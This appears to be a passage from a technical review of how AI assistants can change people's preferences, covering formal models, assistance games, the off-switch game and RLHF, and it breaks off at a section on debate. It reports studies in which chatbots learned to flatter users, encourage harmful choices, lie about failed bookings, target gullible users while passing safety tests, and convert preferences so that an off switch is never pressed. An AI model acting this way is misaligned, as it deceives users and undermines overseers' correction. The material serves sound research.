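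Carroll and colleagues prove that once a developer has chosen an objective, an ordinary decision process with one reward function can always express it. In the proof, the state includes the whole history and the entire reward comes at the end. To express final evaluation over ten evenings, the reward function would give 1,000 after ten evenings of conspiracies and 100 after ten evenings of nothing. The same method can express initial evaluation, which leaves natural Bob alone, so it doesn't help the developer choose between the two objectives.

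The numbers alone also can't determine what the AI should do, because the same numbers can fit a story that calls for a different verdict. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and energetic Diana values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Energetic Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana, because they trust the energetic Diana more than the tired one.

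Anyone who holds both views has to reject every rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores, since such a rule must treat the two cases alike. Real-time evaluation over three or more steps leads to nudging Diana and converting Bob, while initial evaluation leads to neither. One can avoid the conflict by denying that the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her may be paternalistic, and she may have a good reason to rest.

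Another response is that the model leaves out a difference between the two cases, which is that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and exercise doesn't give Diana any. A richer model could record which beliefs are true and score every evening by what the person would want if they knew the facts. This would probably separate Bob from Diana, but only because somebody decided that false beliefs disqualify a judgment and built that decision into the objective. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could list every such consideration in advance or get people to express them all as scores. One rule written for people like Diana might be enough for a fitness app, but a general assistant will meet people like both Diana and Bob, and it may not be able to tell them apart from the scores it learns.

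### Limits of the model

The model assumes that every reward function and the effect of every action on the person are known. In practice, developers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to do this by studying many people in many cognitive states. Their approach assumes that people in the same state would score things alike and change in the same way.

Developers would need such estimates to know how often real systems would convert anyone, though the estimates would not settle whose judgment should count, as Alice's case showed. A system can learn to exploit an influence only if it discovers the influence during training, and few people change as completely as Bob does in one evening. Most of the shifts measured in experiments with chatbots and social media feeds were small, but small gains could add up. If believer Bob gave an evening of conspiracies only 15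 instead of 100, converting him would still beat leaving him alone from the 24th evening on. Whether a system would discover such a slow gain during training is an empirical question. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proof that each objective can fail, and call for studies in realistic settings with data from real people.

The definition of influence also needs a baseline in which the system meaningfully does nothing. Bob's system can show him no conspiracies, but a social media feed has to put something at the top. Researchers have compared feeds with a chronological feed, random recommendations, a different algorithm and no platform. The same feed could count as influencing people by one of these comparisons and not by another. For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean silence, a bland reply or never having existed. Carroll and colleagues still find such a baseline useful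 for theory, and advise more caution about influence in settings where it is hard to define. The totals in Bob's table do not require a baseline, since they only add up scores, but one is needed to tell whether the policy with the highest total influenced him.

Finally, the model has no explicit meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Its reward functions score actions and what happens in the world, but not the move from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob can object to an evening of conspiracies, but he cannot say that he would happily read about them as long as he did not come to believe them. Tired Diana cannot say that she wishes she enjoyed exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes of cognitive state directly. This could help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if tired Diana would welcome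 becoming energetic and natural Bob would hate becoming a believer. But believer Bob may be just as unwilling to change back, and the developer would then have to decide whose meta-preferences count.

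## Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot work together to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard form, usually called CIRL. The paper starts from the fact that people often misstate their objectives. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In CIRL, the robot aims from the start to earn reward for the person, but nobody programs in what she finds rewarding. The robot learns that by watching what she does.

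Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. But a robot that adopted that reward function as its own would watch someone drink coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. A CIRL robot would learn that the person wants coffee and make it for her.

### The rules of the game

At the start, chance draws a reward parameter $\theta$, which determines what the person wants. She can see it and the robot can't. At each step, both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward,

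$$R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta),$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the robot's. The definition describes the reward parameters as "static", so $\theta$ keeps one value from the first step to the last. In the DR-MDP, the same letter stood for a cognitive state that could change at every step.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, she gains by teaching it what she values. In one example, they make paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to her, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. But if she made two staples, a robot that assumed she was choosing as she would alone would overestimate her preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her instead of the 50 she would get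 from 50 of each. She does better to make one of each, so that the robot does the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this sort of teaching from experienced users.

### Noisy choices and the robot's belief

The original solution assumes that the person always picks her best action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes this assumption with the Boltzmann model, under which Alice picked her salad on 73% of evenings. In the formula, an action's value is now $Q$, the total reward the person can expect after taking it, given how the robot plans to respond. In the paper's cooking task, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. Both dishes need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. If she wants soup, starting with tomatoes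 has a high $Q$ partly because the robot can then work out what to do next.

The robot uses the same formula to infer a person's preferences from her choices. Suppose she orders A or B every evening, values her favourite 1 point above the other, and has $\beta = 1$. If the robot starts with even odds on whether she is an A-lover or a B-lover, each order of A multiplies the odds on A-lover by about 2.7, and each order of B divides them by the same amount. After three orders of A, the odds on A-lover are about 20 to 1.

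Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about $\theta$, without remembering how it arrived at that belief. Three orders of A give odds of 20 to 1, and so do ten orders of A and seven of B, in any sequence. The robot should act the same way next in both cases, because $\theta$ is the only thing the person knows that the robot doesn't, and it never changes.

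In later versions of the game, the robot considers many more possibilities about the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds the person's degree of rationality to what the robot has to infer. But adding possibilities in this way does not let the game represent a person whose preferences change.

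### When the parameter can move

If tastes can change, the sequence of orders matters. Seven orders of B at the end of the record suggest that the person has switched, while seven scattered ones look like slips. A robot that assumes a static $\theta$ draws the same conclusion from both records. Malik and colleagues' rule for moving from one step to the next gives any change in $\theta$ a probability of zero. Suppose the person orders A ten times running, which puts the odds that they prefer A at about 22,000 to 1, and then becomes a B-lover who orders B on 73% of evenings. The robot will need about 22 more evenings, on average, to return to even odds.

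A developer can fix this lag by giving $\theta$ a small chance of changing at each step, so that recent choices count for more than old ones. This works if the person's preferences change on their own, but it is not enough if the robot's actions also change them.

Some of those effects don't cause problems for the theory. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that unlocks doors in a maze while a person heads for a goal that the learner doesn't know. The doors it unlocks affect which route she takes, and therefore the evidence it learns from. But her goal doesn't change, and the learner can work it out faster by unlocking the right doors.

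It is different when the robot can change the goal. Suppose an assistant can earn 6 points per round serving a B-lover or 10 serving an A-lover. The person is a B-lover, and converting her takes one round, which earns 0. If each round counts by her taste at the time (real-time evaluation), the totals over $H$ rounds are

$$\text{leave her alone: } 6H, \qquad \text{convert her: } 10(H-1).$$

Leaving her alone yields more total reward over two rounds (12 versus 10), but converting her yields more over three (20 versus 18) and over ten (90 versus 60). In CIRL, the robot's objective is to maximize the person's reward, but that reward is no longer a single quantity once $\theta$ can take two values in the same game.

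The robot's uncertainty doesn't stop it from changing the person's preferences here, although it is supposed to make the robot careful. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be either type, and can find out which by spending one round on questions that earn 0 points. After asking, it can expect an average of 8 points a round. If it instead spends that round making sure she is an A-lover, it can expect 10. Both options remove the uncertainty, but the second also ensures that she has the preferences that are easier to satisfy.

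The forum post *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* describes this as the generic way that instructing an AI to satisfy human preferences fails, because the AI does best if the human agrees to whichever utility function it can most easily score highly on. The post also notes that rescaling the functions changes which one is easiest. Counting 12 instead of 6 for serving a B-lover would not itself change anyone's choice between A and B, but the assistant would then leave B-lovers alone and, over seven rounds or more, convert A-lovers.

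### Russell's discussion of preference change

Stuart Russell, who co-invented CIRL, presented it to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The approach rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell was aware that machines can change preferences. In a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms that maximize clicks learn to make people more predictable.

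*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's book, reports his answer as having the machine optimize human preferences themselves rather than a proxy for them. The reader did not see how this would work. Such an objective does address a machine that fakes signs of satisfaction or collects clicks from people who get nothing out of clicking. But the converted A-lover does get what she now prefers, so the objective still favours converting her unless it specifies which preferences count.

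According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell also asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B instead. It could not if she judged by her present taste alone, since she would end up pursuing what she now thinks is worse. Yet some people do try to change their tastes. In *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale AI risks, Russell and Andrew Critch accept that assistance games "in their simplest form" do not address preferences that the technology itself changes. They add that some users might endorse an AI changing their core values, while others would find the idea horrific.

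### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that a robot unsure of what the person wants has a reason to let her do it. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to her. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch. It can shut itself down, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait while she decides. Compared with the better of the first two options, waiting gains

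$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 6, because she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. If the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction $e$ of cases, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot does better to ignore her when her error rate is above 40%. The researchers accept this consequence and note that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

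The argument depends on the person basing her decision on what the plan is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. If the robot can influence her decision, that decision might no longer reflect the plan's worth to her, and whether the argument still holds depends on how the robot influences her.

Suppose the robot can talk her into approving any plan, without changing what the plan is worth to her. Bad plans then go ahead along with good ones, and the average value is 2. This is no better than bypassing the switch, and worse than waiting for her honest verdict. So the argument still holds, and the robot also has a reason to keep her well informed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists a similar requirement from Carey and Everitt, that a system should keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help.

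Now suppose the robot can change her preferences so that the plan is worth 10 to her either way. If the objective counts the preferences she has when the plan is carried out, changing them is worth 10, while leaving them alone and waiting for her decision is worth only 6. The robot doesn't tamper with the off switch, and she is free to press it, but she never does because she decides rationally by her new preferences, which favor the plan. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) counts an off switch as functional if the system ends up shut down when it waits and the person replies "off", so this switch would qualify.

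If the objective counted only her original preferences, changing them would be worth 2 and the robot would wait. The off-switch argument therefore needs a target that the robot can't change, and making the robot uncertain about the target doesn't prevent it from changing the target. The argument also needs a robot that is already trying to maximize the person's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving this a difficult open problem. It covers only a single decision in which her response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide whether to go ahead.

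### People who are still learning their tastes

A person's choices can also change because she is finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as repeated choices among options whose payoffs she doesn't know. In each round, she requests an option, the robot supplies either that option or a different one, and she experiences the result. The robot sees her requests but not how much she enjoys the results. The payoffs stay fixed, and only her knowledge of them changes.

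In theory, a robot can easily help someone who knows her preferences but sometimes makes mistakes, by supplying whatever she requests most often. If she is still learning what she prefers, the same policy can fail permanently. Suppose a woman tries two ways of arranging her desk, and the better one happens to go badly on the first day. She asks for the other, the robot keeps supplying it, and she never learns that the first is better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by trying every option again from time to time, less and less often, provided that she mostly requests whatever has worked best for her so far.

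In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a learner who nearly always picked the best option so far gained 2.13 points from a robot that modelled her learning correctly, and lost 3.95 points with one that assumed she already knew her tastes. Four of the five kinds of simulated learner did worse with a robot that made this assumption than with no help. The learner who gained most from help followed a crude rule of repeating an option if it had rewarded her last time and switching if it had not. She did badly alone, but the robot could infer from her requests exactly what she had experienced, and together they did almost as well as the best unassisted learner.

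Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that a learner can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. For example, if two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, an expert knows that her choice of button makes no difference, so it doesn't reveal which fruit she prefers. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again shows that she likes apples. But the robot has to account for her learning. In a simulated grid task with 25 possible reward functions, a robot that modeled a learner as an expert assigned the true function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Robots that allowed for learning but modeled it somewhat inaccurately usually did much better.

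These models aim at informed preferences, and assume that people's tastes already exist and can be discovered. But Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option can make people value it more. A robot that keeps supplying A so that a person can find out whether she likes it may therefore make her like it. Her requests would look the same whether she had discovered the taste or acquired it, and a model with fixed payoffs would treat it as discovered.

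### Preferences on a schedule and preferences that react

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the static parameter with a preference that can differ in each of the game's $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Neither knows at first what the other's actions will mean, so they have to develop a common code as they play.

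Success is measured by regret, which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of what they would have earned with the best fixed code, chosen with hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods for cases where the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, however erratic it is. With these methods, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, but it is measured against only a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best code's reward. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning method of her own. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computing problems, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists believe.

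The guarantee fails if preferences can react to earlier rounds. Suppose a woman wants tea, coffee or juice each morning, and can tell her assistant which only by ringing a bell once or twice. The assistant brings one drink, and the reward is 1 if it is the right one. With two signals, a fixed code can cover only two of the three drinks. She wanted the least frequent drink on at most a third of the mornings, so a code for the other two would have succeeded on at least two thirds.

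Now let an adversary choose her preference each morning, knowing everything that has happened and how likely each player is to do what. Some drink will always have at most an even chance of arriving when she wants it. To see why, suppose that tea and coffee both have a better than even chance. Then there must be one signal to which the assistant brings tea more than half the time, and another to which it brings coffee more than half the time. That uses up both signals, so juice arrives less than half the time whichever she sends, and the adversary makes her want juice. The pair can expect to succeed on at most half the mornings, and the loss is at least

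$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

per round. Over 600 mornings, they lose at least 100 drinks compared with the best code, and the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' Theorem B.2 extends this to any game of this kind with at least two signals and more preferences than signals.

The negative result uses the full benchmark, so it doesn't directly contradict the positive one. In the drinks example, the weakened benchmark is 63% of two thirds, or 42%, and a pair that succeeds half the time would beat it. But with five drinks and four signals, the best code succeeds on at least 80% of mornings, and the adversary can still hold the pair to 50%, just below the weakened benchmark of 50.6%.

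This is a worst case. Real people's preferences don't shift towards whichever drink the assistant is most likely to get wrong. People whose tastes drift towards what an assistant does well would make its job easier, as the converted A-lover does. The theorem shows that a learning guarantee needs some limit on how preferences can react to the assistant.

Low regret would not rule out the assistant changing what the woman wants either. The hindsight comparison takes her wishes as they occurred and measures how well another code would have served them. If the assistant turned her into someone who always wants tea, and then brought her tea every morning, its regret from then on would be zero.

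## Learning from human feedback

In an assistance game, a robot works out what a person wants by watching what she does. Companies that train chatbots mostly ask people for their preferences instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The developer then uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

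### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one unit wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three wins 95%. This is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, applied to answers instead of dinners.

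Training adjusts the scores to best predict people's choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, A scores one unit higher than B. The difference is the same whether all 100 raters mildly prefer A and sometimes slip, or 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The model therefore treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared preference, and it treats a rater's change of mind from one week to the next the same way. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting reward function as a mixture of different people in different states of mind, which nobody has deliberately weighed against each other.

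Noise of this kind averages out, but a bias that raters share does not. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user, which raises raters' judgment of it by one unit. The flattering answer now wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model learns only from these choices, so it scores that answer one unit higher, as if it were better. More comparisons would not remove this bias. The estimated lead would typically differ from one unit by about 0.2 with 100 comparisons and by about 0.02 with 10,000. Even if the flattering answer were half a unit worse in other ways, it would win 62% of the time.

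The last stage can magnify the bias. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the chatbot before this stage, and $k$ measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot initially gave the flattering answer half the time, training would raise that to 73% at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 3$.

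Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a chatbot agree more with a user's false belief if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training, comparing these averages can give the wrong prediction. Suppose a chatbot corrects the user half the time and otherwise picks one of ten agreeing answers at random. Nine of these beat the correction in 60% of comparisons, and the tenth, which is dangerous, loses to it in 99%. The dangerous answer pulls the average score of the agreeing answers below that of the correction. But training at $k = 1$ nearly eliminates that answer and makes the other nine more common, so the chatbot ends up agreeing 57% of the time.

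Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, and for each they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

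### How much raters favour agreement

The one-unit figure is only a convenient example, and the actual preference for agreement seems to be weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. When one answer agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The answers also differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of agreement. Raters were often right to favour agreement, because many users' claims were correct.

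When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the results differed between collections. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people chose the more agreeable response more often, by 23 percentage points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, they chose the less agreeable response more often, by 2 points. This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter because people everywhere reward flattery. RLHF could still contribute, though, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices without training a chatbot on them, and optimization can magnify a small preference. By the formula above, if people prefer an answer 59% of the time, training at $k = 3$ would make the chatbot give it about three quarters of the time.

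Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. An independent rater who knows that a claim is false has less reason to favour the answer that endorses it.

### Whose judgment the ratings record

Who rates the chatbot, and when, determines which kind of influence it gets credit for. The table follows Carroll and colleagues' comparison of training methods with the objectives in their formal model. They stress that the matches are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions.

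| Source of feedback | Judgment that training targets | Influence that can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| A paid rater reads one answer | The rater's, just after reading | Persuading or flattering the rater within that answer |
| A user rates every reply, and training adds up the ratings | The user's, at each moment | Making the user easier to please later in the conversation |
| A user rates a whole conversation at the end | The user's, at the end | Anything that improves the final verdict |
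| A developer records what a user wants, then trains on long simulated conversations | The user's, at the start | Steering the user towards whatever the recorded preferences score highly |

In standard RLHF, a paid rater judges one answer at a time. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final evaluation, because the rater judges the whole answer in whatever state of mind it has left her. If the whole answer counts as one step, it resembles an objective limited to one step ahead. Either way, changing the rater's mind as she reads can raise an answer's rating, but changing what Alice will want next month can't.

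Single-turn training removes the reward for making people easier to please later, but it still rewards influence that takes effect before they give a rating. It can also encourage influence whose harms come later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system can show a user clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes the user trust its recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it.

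Repeated retraining can bring the longer horizon back. Suppose that on each of Alice's ten evenings an assistant picks only the next order, but bases its choice on her predicted total satisfaction over all the remaining evenings, using records of similar users. Its first version orders salad every time, apart from a few random trials. In the records, soothing health-minded users on the first evening leads to a total of about 0, because they become carefree and then keep getting salads, which they now value at 0. But in the trials, carefree users value a burger evening at 3, so the second version orders burgers for them and salads for everyone else. In the records from this second version, soothing on the first evening leads to a total of 27, compared with 10 for ordering salad, so the third version soothes health-minded users on the first evening.

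None of the three versions planned beyond the next order. Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining eventually reaches the same policy as long-horizon training if the predictions are accurate enough. They note that in 2016 YouTube chose individual videos by expected watch time over a whole session. Their result requires a long-term measure. If an assistant predicted only the coming evening's score, judged by Alice's taste at the start of that evening, it would choose salad (1) over soothing (0) no matter how often its developer retrained it.

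Retraining on short-term ratings may not undo reward lock-in, because each round collects opinions from people whom the previous version of the AI has already influenced.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what training on users' own ratings might do. Language models played all the users, and the researchers' prompts shaped what these simulated users would reward.

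The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training that almost always behaved well. They collected conversations with it, trained it on the thumbs up and thumbs down, and repeated the cycle with the new version. Conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four kinds of task:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
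- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Other users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

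These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others sensible advice. The susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target them without that hint. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

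This kind of targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

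Most of these results do not involve changed preferences. In the false booking, the chatbot exploits what the user cannot see, and the therapy and political chatbots endorse what the user already wants or believes. The advice task comes closest, because the chatbot affects what people decide to do. But the researchers designed that task so that users would enjoy the harmful activity and rate the chatbot higher afterwards, a set-up they call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where changing a user early could lead to higher ratings later, but training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The experiments therefore left largely untested the incentive that the formal model predicts for long horizons.

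The experiment is good evidence that models learn through training to find and exploit whatever earns approval, but because its users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would reward such treatment. Williams and colleagues reply that a tiny minority would be enough for a model to learn this behavior. Their reply is plausible if susceptible people are as easy to identify from conversation as the simulated ones were.

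Later work suggests that real chatbots respond to such cues, even without targeted training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before a question written for that user. With the profile, every model agreed inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

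### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits the prediction that training on users' ratings encourages flattery, but the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. Comparing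 two models that differed only in whether they were trained with the new signal would give much stronger evidence.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them, and a test based on the same kind of approval is unlikely to catch the problem.

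In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people come to resent, just as a longer horizon helps against clickbait. But it could also reward a chatbot for making its users easier to satisfy; Alice's soothing assistant, for example, would do very well on a survey of long-term satisfaction.

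### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to flag conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed the AI moral judgments or important personal decisions. In one pattern, users kept asking whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave confident verdicts without helping them clarify what they valued in a relationship.

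Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development. The flags mark potential for harm. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person had valued beforehand, so they could not tell how often Claude had changed those values.

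Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when it showed that the user had already made a judgment or taken an action at odds with their own values, often because the user expressed regret. For example, some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and came back to say that the words weren't really theirs. Users seem to have approved of these conversations until they recognized the problem.

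These comparisons don't show that the risky behaviour itself caused the approval. People who ask a chatbot to take their side may generally give high ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. But if people had noticed and disliked the behaviour, the ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model favours such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that Anthropic's reward model scored highest. Developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers took over the user's judgment about as often as the others. So the reward model had not learned the preference that the thumbs-up data suggest, but training with it would not reduce the behaviour either. The AI grader that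 classified the answers was inconsistent, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

The problem also remains when developers replace human raters with AI judges that follow written principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges told to value the opposite.

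### Feedback after the consequences

If people approve of bad advice until they see the results, developers could wait and ask them later. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and a chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which delays the rating without exposing anyone to real harm. A model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next, and an evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but what happens after a given purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

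The researchers trained shopping assistants with either immediate or hindsight feedback, using a larger language model in place of human evaluators. With immediate feedback, simulated customers grew more satisfied during training while their purchases served them worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant trained with immediate feedback falsely claimed that two models had it. The assistant trained with hindsight feedback told the customer that none of the available models had 8K.

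They then tested the two kinds of assistant with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
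|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good in the first row alone, but the other rows strongly support delayed feedback wherever people know what they want and can check whether they got it.

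But the method assumes that users' preferences stay the same. Liang and colleagues represent those preferences by a fixed parameter, and in their human study they told each participant what to look for, such as 8K resolution. An assistant that can change preferences could persuade a customer to stop caring about resolution. She would then buy a 4K television, learn that it was 4K, and still give a high rating with full knowledge of the facts. Bob the believer would likewise approve of his evenings of conspiracy theories in hindsight. Waiting for the outcome makes feedback depend less on predictions the chatbot can distort, but it also brings the training target closer to final evaluation, which rewards changing the person who will judge.

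A developer could instead show Alice the simulated outcome before she has used the assistant, including that after ten evenings she would be eating burgers and feeling happy about it. The assistant could not then have influenced the preferences she judges it by. But Alice would be judging a change she has not yet experienced, and training on her judgment would risk reward lock-in.

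## Debate before a human judge

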